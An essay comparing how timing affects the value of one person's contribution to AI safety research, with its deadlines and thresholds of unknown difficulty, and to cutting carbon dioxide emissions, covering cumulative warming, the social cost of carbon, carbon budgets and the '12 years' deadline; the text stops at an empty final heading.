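# Cumulative Harm in Climate Change and Deadlines in AI Safety: How Timing Affects the Value of One Person's Contribution

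## Two ways a contribution can matter

Climate change and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are collective problems, in which the outcome depends on what a very large number of people do and almost nobody's own share is big enough to notice. Carbon dioxide does harm by building up in the air, so a tonne from a flight this year adds to everything people have emitted since the industrial revolution. AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious damage, may be more like building a sea wall before a storm, where the same work protects nobody if it is finished a week after the flood. The value of one person's effort therefore depends on how small contributions add up and on when they arrive. Timing may matter a great deal in AI safety but rather little for carbon dioxide.

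One person is thinking of skipping a flight. Another is thinking of accepting a job on a small safety team at an AI company. Both suspect that their decision will change nothing, since the plane will take off anyway and the company will release its next model with or without one more researcher.

In *Ten people on the inside*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2025) considered a case close to the second person's. He imagined a careless AI company where only ten employees take seriously the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. The ten have perhaps 3% of the company's computing budget, and they can introduce only measures that need few resources and disrupt so little that their colleagues will tolerate them. Shlegeris thought that such a team could still cut the risk substantially, and that ten people are much better than none. Some readers who replied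 were less hopeful. One objected that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work, and that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much.

Even if Shlegeris is right about the ten, the person with the job offer still needs to know what an eleventh would add. This is the *marginal contribution*, the difference that one extra unit of emissions, money or work makes, given what everyone else does. The total does not determine its size, so an extra unit can matter a lot when the total is small and can make no difference when the total is enormous.

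### Adding to a stock

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up over time, such as all the carbon dioxide emitted so far. A *flow* is the amount added to a stock per unit of time, such as yearly emissions. If a country halves its yearly emissions, it halves the flow, and the stock keeps growing, but more slowly.

Suppose that harm depends on the stock alone. Write S for the sum of all emissions and h(S) for the harm that this total causes. Someone who adds a small amount e changes the harm by

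h(S + e) − h(S) ≈ h′(S) × e

where h′(S) is the slope of the harm curve, meaning the extra harm per extra unit when the total stands at S. No date appears anywhere in the expression. S is a sum, and a sum comes out the same in whatever order people add its parts. If the curve bends upwards, so that harm grows faster than the total, every unit becomes more damaging, but this applies to the early units as much as to the late ones. For carbon dioxide the first link in the chain is simpler still, because warming rises almost in a straight line with cumulative emissions. (The expression does leave out when the harm falls. A tonne emitted today starts warming the planet sooner than a tonne emitted in twenty years, even if both add about the same amount in the end.)

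Some philosophers deny that one person's emissions do any harm. The philosopher John Broome calls them "individual denialists". In the summary of his 2019 article "Against denialism", which appears in Broome (2024), *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, he replies that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities. The reply matters because the slope formula assumes that harm rises smoothly with emissions, and a denialist can say that harm actually rises in steps and that a single plane flight almost never triggers the next one.

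Such a step is a *threshold*, an amount at which the outcome changes sharply. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan gave the example of a village that lives off a small lake. The fish population can recover from a few extra catches, but it crashes once several dozen villagers each take one fish too many. Somebody's fish triggered the crash, but nearly everyone who overfished can truthfully say that it would have happened without them.

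Kagan answers with the example of a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time 25 have sold. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on the farm and one triggers an order for 25 chickens. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the slaughter of 25. The expected harm is therefore one chicken slaughtered, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. More generally, if n people act and one unknown act among them triggers a total harm B, each act has an expected harm of B/n. The same reasoning applies to the empty seat on the plane, which usually changes nothing, but an airline that sees enough empty seats will drop a flight.

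Kagan separated this from cases in which every act changes something by an amount too small for anyone to feel. His example is a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to detect. No single switch has even a small chance of triggering a noticeable change, so the argument from 1 in n does not apply, and Kagan thought such cases need a different and more complicated treatment.

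The B/n result also depends on people not knowing where the threshold lies. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) discuss a case from Julia Nefsky in which people do know. Three people want to buy food for two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 bill, another a $10 bill and the last only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter brings the total to $15.25, which is still less than the $16 needed for a fourth. Since everyone can work this out beforehand, the quarter has no chance of feeding anybody. If the price were unknown, the quarter would have a small chance of paying for another bar. Nye, Youngman and Williams conclude that the strength of a person's reason to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefit,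 and they apply this to choices between causes as well as to the choice of whether to help at all.

Economists study the same structure as a "discrete public good", which a group obtains only if its members' total contributions exceed a threshold. McBride (2003) showed mathematically that more uncertainty about the threshold can raise contributions when the good is very valuable and lower them when it is not. His experiment only moderately supported these predictions, and the subjects did not behave as if they were maximising their expected payoff. They did respond to the right quantity, giving more when they thought their own contribution was more likely to decide the outcome.

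### A limit on the amount and a limit on the time

A *deadline* is a time after which a contribution no longer counts, or counts for much less. A deadline limits time, whereas a threshold limits an amount, and either can exist without the other. Proving a mathematical conjecture has a threshold but no deadline, since it may take an unknown amount of work but there is no date after which the proof would be worthless. A written exam that awards a mark for each correct answer has a deadline but no threshold, since each mark counts whatever the total, but an answer written after the bell gets no marks. The sea wall has both, since it must be high enough and must be in place before the storm.

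For a research problem, the limit on the amount is its *difficulty*, the total work needed to solve it, which is usually unknown in advance. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) uses a deliberately simple definition of difficulty as a critical amount of resources, D. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending less does not solve it at all. This definition suits one-off problems, especially research questions, whose difficulty people may not know even to within a factor of ten. It suits a job like giving every child a laptop much less well, because planners can work out the cost of one laptop and multiply by the number of children.

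Difficulty can also be defined as a rate. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) assumes that a researcher pursuing a good approach may succeed at any moment, at an unknown rate that is lower for harder problems. A researcher who fails is then unsure whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. The fixed total D is cruder, but it makes the comparison with a stock of emissions much clearer.

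Let T be the deadline for solving the problem, and let W be all the relevant work that people have done by then. They solve it in time only if W is at least D. If everyone knew both W and D, most individual contributions would be worthless. Suppose the others were certain to complete 600 researcher-years of work by the deadline, where a researcher-year is one researcher's work for a year. One more would be unnecessary if D were 500 and futile if D were 900. It would make a difference only if the others were going to fall short of D by at most one researcher-year.

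In practice nobody knows D or T, and the value of extra work comes from that uncertainty. Write W(s) for the total that everyone will have done by some date s. A unit of work that someone finishes at time t raises this total by one for every date after t, and it leaves the total unchanged for every earlier date. So the unit can matter only if the deadline falls after t, and even then only if the difficulty happens to lie in the narrow gap between what the others will have done and that amount plus one. Putting the two conditions together gives

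value of the unit = V × Σ P(T = s) × f(W(s)), summed over all dates s later than t

V is the value of having the solution in time, and P(T = s) is the probability that the deadline falls on date s. f is the probability density of the difficulty D, and f(W(s)) is roughly the chance that D lies within one unit above W(s), in which case one more unit turns failure into success. The sign Σ means the sum of the product over all possible deadlines after t.

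The formula rests on three assumptions that a user may want to relax: the date and the difficulty are independent, nobody else works more or less because of the extra unit, and a late solution is worth nothing. The most similar published formula is in Cotton-Barratt (2015), *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, where the value of a little extra work on a risk is the probability of facing that risk multiplied by the probability that a marginal unit of work solves it. Cotton-Barratt used this product to compare AI that comes soon with AI that comes later. The sum over s applies it to each possible date.

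### A thousand researcher-years and a thousand units of pollution

Suppose that a safety problem is equally likely to require anything from 0 to 1,000 researcher-years of work, and that the total done by the deadline will stay within that range. The density f is then 1/1,000, so each researcher-year, whether the tenth or the nine-hundredth, adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. But if the researcher has a 30% chance of finishing too late, the contribution falls by 30%, to 0.07 percentage points.

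For the pollution, imagine 1,000 equal units that each cause a thousandth of the total damage, whatever the date. One could also suppose that all the damage arrives at once, when the running total crosses some unknown point that is equally likely to be anywhere between the first unit and the last. By Kagan's argument each unit still carries a thousandth of the damage in expectation. A sharp threshold in an unknown place and a steady slope thus give the same answer to a person deciding about one unit, and the same smoothing works for research. The whole remaining difference comes from the date. To see its size, let the deadline be equally likely to fall in each of the next ten years:

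| When the contribution arrives | One researcher-year: added chance of success | One unit of pollution: added share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.10 percentage points | 0.1% |
| End of year 3 | 0.07 percentage points | 0.1% |
| End of year 6 | 0.04 percentage points | 0.1% |
| End of year 9 | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1% |
| After year 10 | 0 | 0.1% |

The researcher who finishes at the end of year 6 does as much work as the one who finishes at the end of year 3, but has a little over half the effect.

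An even spread of difficulty simplifies the arithmetic but is probably wrong. For problems people know almost nothing about, the Global Priorities Project prefers a curve on which each doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success. A belief split between two extremes can change the example's result more. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of needing fewer than 100 researcher-years and a 50% chance of needing more than 10,000, and that 1,000 will go into it regardless. The 50% chance of success seems to leave plenty of room for improvement, but an extra year adds nothing, because there is no chance that the problem needs close to 1,000. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) raises this worry about efforts to bring about a very good long-run future. If that goal is either very easy or almost impossible, and we do not know which, work on it is worth less than one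 would expect from the middling odds.

Years of research are also not interchangeable. In the formula, finishing earlier is never worse, because finishing later can only remove terms from the sum. But the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that very early work may aim at the wrong target, because people see distant dangers poorly. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This is a reason to count a misdirected year as a fraction of a unit of W, but it doesn't add value to well-aimed work that comes after the deadline.

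### The deadline view among AI safety researchers

People in AI safety often describe the deadline view in blunter terms than the formula. In the discussion under Shlegeris's essay, one reader said an ambitious but costly approach to safety seemed less promising than weaker, cheaper measures because the only techniques that count are those that ["actually get deployed in time"]. Another reader agreed, but warned against planning only for the average arrival date, because plans differ so much in usefulness that someone's best option may be one that helps only in a minority of possible futures. This also follows from the formula, since a date with a small probability can still contribute most of the sum if extra work would be unusually likely to change the outcome on that date.

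Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) bet that within five to ten years the field would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He also thought that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the research could succeed completely and still come too late. But he added that the race was not all-or-nothing, because each advance lets researchers find more of a model's faults. His version therefore resembles the exam more than the sea wall, because the work has a deadline but no single total below which it is useless.

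If T is the problem, people can also try to change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities and estimated that even an extra year or two, spent on making models safe, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026) responded to that essay's sequel in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing that it would take many years of slowdown to get the risk very low, which amounts to a much higher estimate of D.

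## One tonne of carbon dioxide

In *Utilitarianism and climate change* (2023), Broome treats a cancelled trip as a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), a convenient unit for someone thinking of skipping a flight. Where the tonne is emitted hardly matters, because the gas stays in the air long enough to mix around the globe. Scientists can say fairly precisely how much a tonne warms the planet, but how much that warming hurts people is far less certain.

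### From emission to temperature

Oceans and plants absorb part of each tonne, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Groom and Venmans (2024), in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, describe climate models in which 30% of the extra CO2 has left the air after ten years and 60% after fifty. According to Broome, about a fifth stays for centuries, millennia or longer. Unless people remove the gas, concentrations will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels, according to What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023).

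In the models, a tonne of CO2 raises the temperature for about five years, and the temperature then stays roughly level. The warming doesn't fade along with the gas because the oceans heat up slowly. Just after the emission, most of the extra CO2 is in the air, but the oceans have barely responded to it. Decades later, less of the gas is left in the air, but the oceans have had time to respond, and the two effects nearly cancel.

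The amount of warming that a tonne of CO2 causes hardly depends on how much CO2 the air already holds, because two effects offset each other. The heat that CO2 traps grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so each addition traps less than the one before. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a concentration of 425.6 parts per million for 2025. At that level, one more part per million traps about a third less heat than at the pre-industrial level of roughly 280. But the oceans and plants take up a smaller share of each new tonne as they fill up, so more of it stays in the air.

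As a result, warming is close to proportional to the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. The constant of proportionality is the *warming per tonne*, which scientists call the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). Forster and colleagues use a median of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, so

0.45 °C ÷ 10¹² tonnes = 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C per tonne

or a little under half a trillionth of a degree. The figure can be checked against the whole world's emissions. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, it implies 0.19 °C of warming per decade from CO2. Forster and colleagues put all human-induced warming at 0.27 °C per decade, and the difference comes from other greenhouse gases and from a decline in the polluting particles that cool the planet.

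The *zero emissions commitment* is the further warming that past CO2 emissions would cause if everyone stopped emitting. If the step for each tonne were perfectly flat, this commitment would be almost zero, and temperatures would soon stop rising but would not fall. Its true size is uncertain, and Forster and colleagues count it as a separate term when they estimate how much more CO2 people can emit under a given warming limit.

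### Estimates of the harm

Half a trillionth of a degree is too small to measure, but everyone on Earth and their descendants are exposed to it. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many people it kills. He took DICE-2016, an established economic model of climate change, and added a curve relating global temperature to deaths, which he built from published studies. He then calculated how many more people would die between 2020 and 2100 if the world emitted one extra tonne in 2020. On a path to 4.1 °C of warming by 2100, he estimated 0.000226 extra deaths, or one for every 4,434 tonnes. His range was −0.000171 to 0.000678, where a negative number means that the extra warming would save lives on balance. His central estimate excludes deaths unrelated to temperature and all deaths after 2100.

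Broome estimated how much life is lost by working backwards from monetary values that another group of researchers had published. He got about four hours per tonne, summed over everyone in the world, and called the result very rough. The two estimates would agree if each death Bressler counted shortened a life by about two years. If the victims lose more than that, Bressler's figure implies greater harm than Broome's, perhaps partly because he assumed a very hot future.

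| Emission | CO2 | Added warming | Expected deaths by 2100, at Bressler's rate | Life lost, at Broome's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 tonne | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C | 0.0002 | 4 hours |
| Lifetime, world average | 347 tonnes | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ °C | 0.08 | 58 days |
| Lifetime, typical European | 560 tonnes | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ °C | 0.13 | 93 days |
| Lifetime, average American | 1,276 tonnes | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ °C | 0.29 | 213 days |

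The philosopher John Nolt reached a larger figure in 2011 with simpler arithmetic. According to *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (Kawall 2011), Nolt put the average American's share of the problem at one two-billionth and assumed that climate change would kill or seriously hurt two billion people over the next thousand years, which makes the average American responsible for one victim. Kawall objected that a tiny share in the suffering of two billion people is less bad than sole responsibility for one person's suffering. He may be right about blame, but the expected harm is the same in both cases.

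Nolt's thousand-year horizon is easier to dispute. Broome expects that once temperatures stop rising, people will gradually adapt, and the new climate will no longer kill them. He had estimated earlier, in 2021, that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

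Economists usually express the harm in money, as the *social cost of carbon*. This is the total damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. Future damage is discounted, so harm counts for less the later it comes. Broome cites $185 per tonne, about half of it from deaths. He thinks this is probably too low, because such estimates leave out the small chance of a catastrophe and generally value deaths in poor countries less than deaths in rich ones.

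Recent estimates vary widely. Venmans, Rickels and Groom (2025), in *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, cite a synthesis of many models with a median of about $63 per tonne and a mean of about $251, which is much higher because a few estimates are extremely large. Estimates for deaths alone also differ widely. Including deaths raised Bressler's social cost from $37 to $258, whereas Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* puts the cost of deaths at $36.60 per tonne, also under high emissions. The lower figure accounts for adaptation to heat and the age of the victims. Researchers are still adding causes of death. According to *Valuing wildfire smoke-related mortality benefits from climate mitigation*, deaths from wildfire smoke in the United States add $11.20 for each tonne emitted in 2025, with a range from −$1.10 to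 $41.60.

### Does every tonne do the same damage?

Most of the economic models assume that damage rises faster than warming. If it rose in proportion to warming, every tonne would do the same damage. In Bressler's central estimate, warming of up to 2 °C causes about 100,000 extra deaths a year, and warming of 4 °C causes more than four million. The same extra emissions therefore cause more deaths each year as the background temperature rises. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause about five deaths between 2046 and 2050, when his scenario has reached 2 °C, and about 40 between 2096 and 2100, when it has reached 4 °C.

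Groom and Venmans use a simpler curve, on which yearly damage grows with the square of warming. The yearly damage from one more tonne is therefore proportional to existing warming. Human-induced warming stood at 1.37 °C in 2025. At twice that level, 2.74 °C, the same tonne would do twice as much harm each year, even if the economy had not grown.

Because the curve steepens, dividing total damage by total emissions, as Nolt in effect did, understates the damage from one more tonne. If the damage is a × S², where S is the stock of emissions and a is a constant, the average damage per tonne is a × S, but one more tonne adds about 2a × S, which is twice the average.

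A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today does nearly all the harm that a tonne emitted in 2060 would do, and it also does harm in the years between. By 2100 both tonnes will have joined the stock, and avoiding either one would make the temperature lower by the same amount. Economists still usually put a higher price on the later tonne, because they add up its damage from the date of emission, and by 2060 the world will probably be hotter and richer.

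What everyone else does makes a much bigger difference. If the world followed the policy that Bressler's model recommends and kept warming to 2.4 °C, a tonne emitted in 2020 would cause 0.000107 deaths, less than half as many as on the hotter path. One estimate of the harm that Venmans and colleagues cite falls from $1,196 per tonne to $192 when the world switches from business as usual to the best available policy. So skipping a flight does the most good in the futures where other people do the least about climate change. One person's own emissions still barely change the harm per tonne, because even a lifetime's worth adds very little to the world's total.

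### Emitting the tonne later

Suppose the traveller takes the flight in ten years instead of today. In Broome's summary of the modelling, the timing of emissions has little effect on how much the world eventually warms, but it does affect when the world reaches that level of warming. He thinks this difference matters morally. Economists who study temporary carbon storage, such as forests planted now and cut down later, have calculated the value of such a delay.

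Delaying a tonne has the same effect as removing a tonne now and putting it back later. The planet is 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C cooler in between, after the usual lag of about five years. Groom and Venmans value a delay of τ years as

value of the delay = SCC now − e^(−rτ) × SCC in τ years

where SCC is the social cost of carbon and r is the yearly discount rate. The difference equals the damage that people avoid during the delay. If emitting later were free, the delay would be worth the whole social cost. In fact the later emission does harm too, and the second term subtracts it.

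| Length of delay | Share of the tonne's social cost avoided |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% |
| 25 years | 24% |
| 50 years | 44% |
| 100 years | 70% |

These shares depend on the discount rate and on how fast the social cost grows. The University of Exeter's *Researchers calculate economic value of temporary carbon reduction*, an announcement of Groom and Venmans's 2023 article *The social value of offsets*, gives a share of 33% for 50 years. A year's delay is worth roughly 1% of the tonne's total harm on either figure.

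The table can also be read the other way round, as the price of acting late. Preventing a tonne ten years from now is worth 90% as much as preventing one today. In the invented research example, work that arrived three years late lost 30% of its value. A one-tonne cut that comes three years late loses about 3%. (This holds for a single tonne. Someone who flies every year and puts off giving it up for ten years adds ten tonnes to the stock for good.)

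Critics of temporary storage think even 1% a year is too generous. Brander and Broekhoff (2023), in *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, point out that a delayed emission accumulates in the air like any other, so a company that discounts its future emissions will overstate what it has done for the climate. They accept that temporary storage can lower peak warming and allow more time for permanent measures. Carbon Market Watch's *Mortgaging the atmosphere* (2023) also objects on legal grounds. The Paris Agreement commits countries to a temperature limit, and a method that accepts later warming in exchange for benefits now can be used to justify exceeding it.

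Groom and Venmans concede much of this. If a government only wants to stay below a temperature limit as cheaply as possible, the best carbon price rises at the discount rate. The two terms in their formula then cancel, and a delay that ends before the world reaches the limit is worth nothing. Without discounting, a delay still prevents some harm, but the total harm from a permanent tonne is infinite in their model, so the delay is worth a vanishingly small fraction of a permanent cut.

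Their main reply is that people who live through the cooler years do benefit. They compare temporary storage to a technology that lowers death rates for a hundred years and then stops working. Few people would reject such a technology for being temporary. They add that a series of temporary removals, each starting when the last one ends, has the same effect as a permanent removal. This reply seems right, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint about false claims, because a company that stores a tonne once for twenty years has not arranged the later removals.

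The dispute hardly matters for the traveller, because if the critics are right, the date of a cut matters even less than Groom and Venmans think. There are better reasons to act early, such as slowing the warming enough for wildlife to adapt. Using a new technology to cut emissions also makes that technology cheaper for later users, and Groom and Venmans report that this learning can be worth 25% to 50% of an early project's cost.

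### Methane

Methane is the second largest cause of climate change after CO2, and it had added about 0.5 °C of warming by the 2010s. It breaks down much faster than CO2, lasting only about twelve years in the air. In *Cumulative Carbon and Just Allocation of the Carbon Commons* (2013), the physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert argued that people could therefore put off cutting methane for two centuries and still get the full benefit within a few decades of starting. He is right about the eventual temperature, but people would have to live with the extra heat during those two centuries.

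If people emit methane at a steady rate, its concentration levels off once as much breaks down each year as they add. The warming from methane therefore depends mostly on the emission rate, and halving that rate lowers the temperature, whereas halving CO2 emissions only slows the rise. The date of an emission also matters more for methane than for CO2 to anyone concerned with the temperature in a particular year. A tonne of methane emitted in 2026 will have done most of its warming long before 2090, while a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2026 will warm the planet about as much in 2090 as in 2040.

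The difference makes it hard to say how much CO2 one tonne of methane is equivalent to. A tonne of methane traps about 82 times as much heat as a tonne of CO2 over 20 years, but only about 30 times as much over a century. Venmans and colleagues propose offsetting a short-lived harm with a short-lived benefit. They calculate that storing 87 tonnes of CO2 for thirty years makes up for the damage from one tonne of methane. With permanent storage the figure is 17 tonnes, but it ranges from 9 to 47 depending on the discount rate, future emissions and the risk that the storage fails. The thirty-year figure varies proportionally less, from 78 to 117, because it doesn't require weighing the next few decades against the distant future.

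Groom and Venmans also respond to critics of temporary storage by pointing to methane. Anyone who cares only about the long-run temperature should be almost indifferent to methane, but hardly any climate scientists are indifferent to it.

### Sinnott-Armstrong and Broome

The best-known case for flying with a clear conscience comes from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to reduce their emissions and concluded that none of them does. His example is a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, just for fun. He argued that the drive doesn't violate the principle against harming others, because climate change is so vast a problem that it would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He still allowed that it may be morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people who save fuel deserve praise.

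The claim that the drive makes no difference, taken literally, conflicts with the physics. No amount of CO2 is known to be too small to warm the climate, and the best estimate of the warming from a kilogram is a thousandth of the warming from a tonne. A defender of Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that nobody could feel such a rise. The drive would then resemble one switch on Kagan's torture machine, whose effect is imperceptible.

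Broome replies that this is wrong about how weather works. According to the summary in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023), he argues that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance now leads to completely different weather around the world within a few decades. The Sunday drive changes when and where typhoons form and who catches cholera, and therefore who lives and who dies. The drive is almost certain to have large effects, which are about as likely to be good as bad. But it also makes the world very slightly warmer, which shifts the odds slightly towards harm, and the social cost of carbon measures that shift.

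This makes the drive unlike the torture machine. A typhoon either hits a city or misses it, and even a very small increase in the odds of a terrible event is a harm in expectation. In *A Reply To My Critics* (2016), Broome also argued more directly that each person's emissions do harm because the total harm is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. Bressler's curve shows that the proportionality is only rough, but the argument requires only that adding to the present stock increases the harm.

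Bakshi thinks Broome's argument proves too much. A person breathes out about a kilogram of CO2 a day, so by Broome's reasoning it would be wrong not to skip a breath now and then. The usual answer is that the carbon in our breath comes from plants that recently took it out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere. Bakshi says Broome cannot use this answer, because he cares only about expected harm. But Broome seems able to use it, since expected harm depends on how much a person adds to the stock. At Broome's rate, a kilogram of CO2 from petrol shortens other people's lives by about 14 seconds in total, while a kilogram from breathing shortens them by almost nothing.

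Bakshi's other objection is that staying at home also changes the weather, and so creates a risk of disaster. This is true, but the random changes are as likely to help as to hurt in both cases, so they cancel when one compares the two cases, while the difference in temperature remains.

Because warming is nearly linear in cumulative emissions, each extra tonne adds about the same warming, whoever emits it and however much others have emitted. Nobody can therefore claim that their own emissions are too small to affect warming. This relationship does not establish how much harm the warming does, and Bressler's range still includes zero. It also leaves open Sinnott-Armstrong's question about obligation, since an act can do expected harm without being forbidden.

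Broome estimates that $10 spent on reliable carbon offsets, which pay for cuts elsewhere, prevents about one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions and so saves about four hours of life. The same $10 given to a good malaria charity saves more than 500 hours. A utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible, should therefore give the money to the malaria charity. But Broome thinks most people accept a duty not to harm others, and someone who accepts it has a reason to offset the flight's emissions even if the money could do more good elsewhere.

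## The 1.5 °C carbon budget and the "twelve years" deadline

If a tonne of CO2 adds about the same warming whenever someone emits it, climate change has no obvious deadline. Since 2018, though, campaigners, newspapers and politicians have often given it a deadline, usually 2030. The date goes back to the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C. Because warming rises with total emissions, a limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions, and the rate of emissions determines when the world reaches that limit.

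### From a temperature to a date

The *remaining carbon budget* is the CO2 that people can still emit with a stated chance of staying under a chosen warming limit. Forster and colleagues calculate it for an even chance of staying under 1.5 °C. They begin with the average human-induced warming of 2016–2025, which was 1.24 °C, and set aside another 0.10 °C for the future effect of methane and other pollutants. That leaves 0.16 °C for CO2. Dividing it by the warming per tonne gives

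(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) °C ÷ 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 360 billion tonnes

This total counts from the middle of the decade, so it includes the 213 billion tonnes that people emitted between then and the end of 2025. Forster and colleagues subtract those emissions and another 7 billion tonnes for feedbacks that the other terms leave out, such as thawing permafrost. That leaves about 140 billion tonnes. The published budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes, and the difference comes from rounding.

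At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the budget will last a little over three years, until early 2029. If the world instead cut emissions in a straight line to zero, the budget would last twice as long, and emissions would have to reach zero in early 2032.

The even odds reflect only the uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) cites a likely range equivalent to 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. At 0.63 °C, the same arithmetic leaves only about 35 billion tonnes. This is close to the 30 billion tonnes given for an 83% chance of staying under the limit in Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, a web page based on the data of Forster and colleagues. The world emits 30 billion tonnes in about nine months.

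The budget also depends on a forecast about other pollutants. Forster and colleagues assume that people will cut methane emissions by about half between 2020 and 2050, and sulphur dioxide, which cools the planet, by about 80%. Depending on how much these emissions actually fall, the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole budget.

### Why the date keeps moving

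The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated the budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The latest estimate in the table below comes from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, an annual update published in November 2026. The last column assumes emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year throughout.

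| Estimate | Budget for 1.5 °C, in billion tonnes | Counted from | Used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | 500 | start of 2020 | late 2031 |
| Annual update, 2025 | 130 | start of 2025 | early 2028 |
| Forster and colleagues, 2026 | 130 | start of 2026 | early 2029 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2026 | 150 | November 2026 | mid-2030 |

Forster and colleagues' estimate of the budget is 370 billion tonnes lower than the IPCC's. Emissions explain about 250 billion tonnes of the drop. Most of the rest comes from better models of the polluting particles that cool the planet. As countries clean up their air, the loss of these particles will add more warming than the IPCC had assumed, which leaves less room for CO2.

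The estimated budget then stayed at 130 billion tonnes, even though the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, because scientists found that human-induced warming had risen by less than they expected. A new version of one temperature dataset had slightly lowered the figures for past warming. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, a year of emissions causes only 0.019 °C of warming, so lowering the estimate of past warming by 0.02 °C adds about a year of emissions to the budget.

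The Global Carbon Project's figure is higher still. A simple countdown from 130 billion tonnes would have left fewer than 100 billion by November 2026. The difference between that and 150 billion corresponds to two or three hundredths of a degree, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate. The date has moved from 2031 to 2028 and back to 2030 within a few years, so it deserves little weight.

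Another way to estimate the date is to extrapolate from the 1.37 °C of warming in 2025 at 0.27 °C per decade, which gives 1.5 °C around 2030. 2024 was the first single year above 1.5 °C, but climatologists average over 20 or 30 years to remove natural swings, so they will be sure of the crossing only some years after it happens.

Emissions, like measurements, change the date when the budget runs out. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, point out that cutting emissions slows the countdown, reaching net zero stops it, and removing CO2 from the air reverses it. Even the cancelled trip delays the date slightly. The world emits about 1,300 tonnes of CO2 a second, so emitting one tonne less postpones the end of the budget by about three-quarters of a millisecond. An average American's lifetime emissions bring it forward by about one second.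 In the sea-wall example, by contrast, the storm comes on the same day however hard people work on the wall.

### How 2030 became a deadline

In an October 2018 special report, the IPCC concluded that the world was likely to reach 1.5 °C of warming between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the current rate. That was 12 to 34 years away, and Asayama and colleagues trace the "12 years" to the near end of this range.

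*Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, a 2019 *New York Times* article by the economist Gernot Wagner and the engineer Constantine Samaras, explains the twelve-year figure differently. It traces the figure to the IPCC's finding that staying under 1.5 °C would require cutting emissions by about half by 2030 and to net zero around the middle of the century. So 2030 was both the earliest likely date for reaching 1.5 °C and a milestone for staying below it. Neither is a date on which a catastrophe begins, but *The Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".

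The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg and the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez repeated the "twelve years" line. School strikes spread around the world, and the British parliament declared a climate emergency. Research institutes in Canada and Germany ran online clocks that counted down to the end of the carbon budget, and in 2023 a clock on the advertising screens at London's Piccadilly Lights counted down to 2030.

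Asayama and colleagues see the deadline as the last of several translations. In a 1992 treaty, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much was dangerous. From the mid-1990s many of them adopted 2 °C as the limit, and scientists later converted the temperature into a budget and the budget into time. The last step appealed to campaigners because running out of time is easier to imagine than a billion tonnes of gas. But it also changed the meaning, because missing a deadline suggests that the work was wasted, while slightly overspending a budget suggests only a slightly worse result.

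### The case against a deadline, and a partial defence

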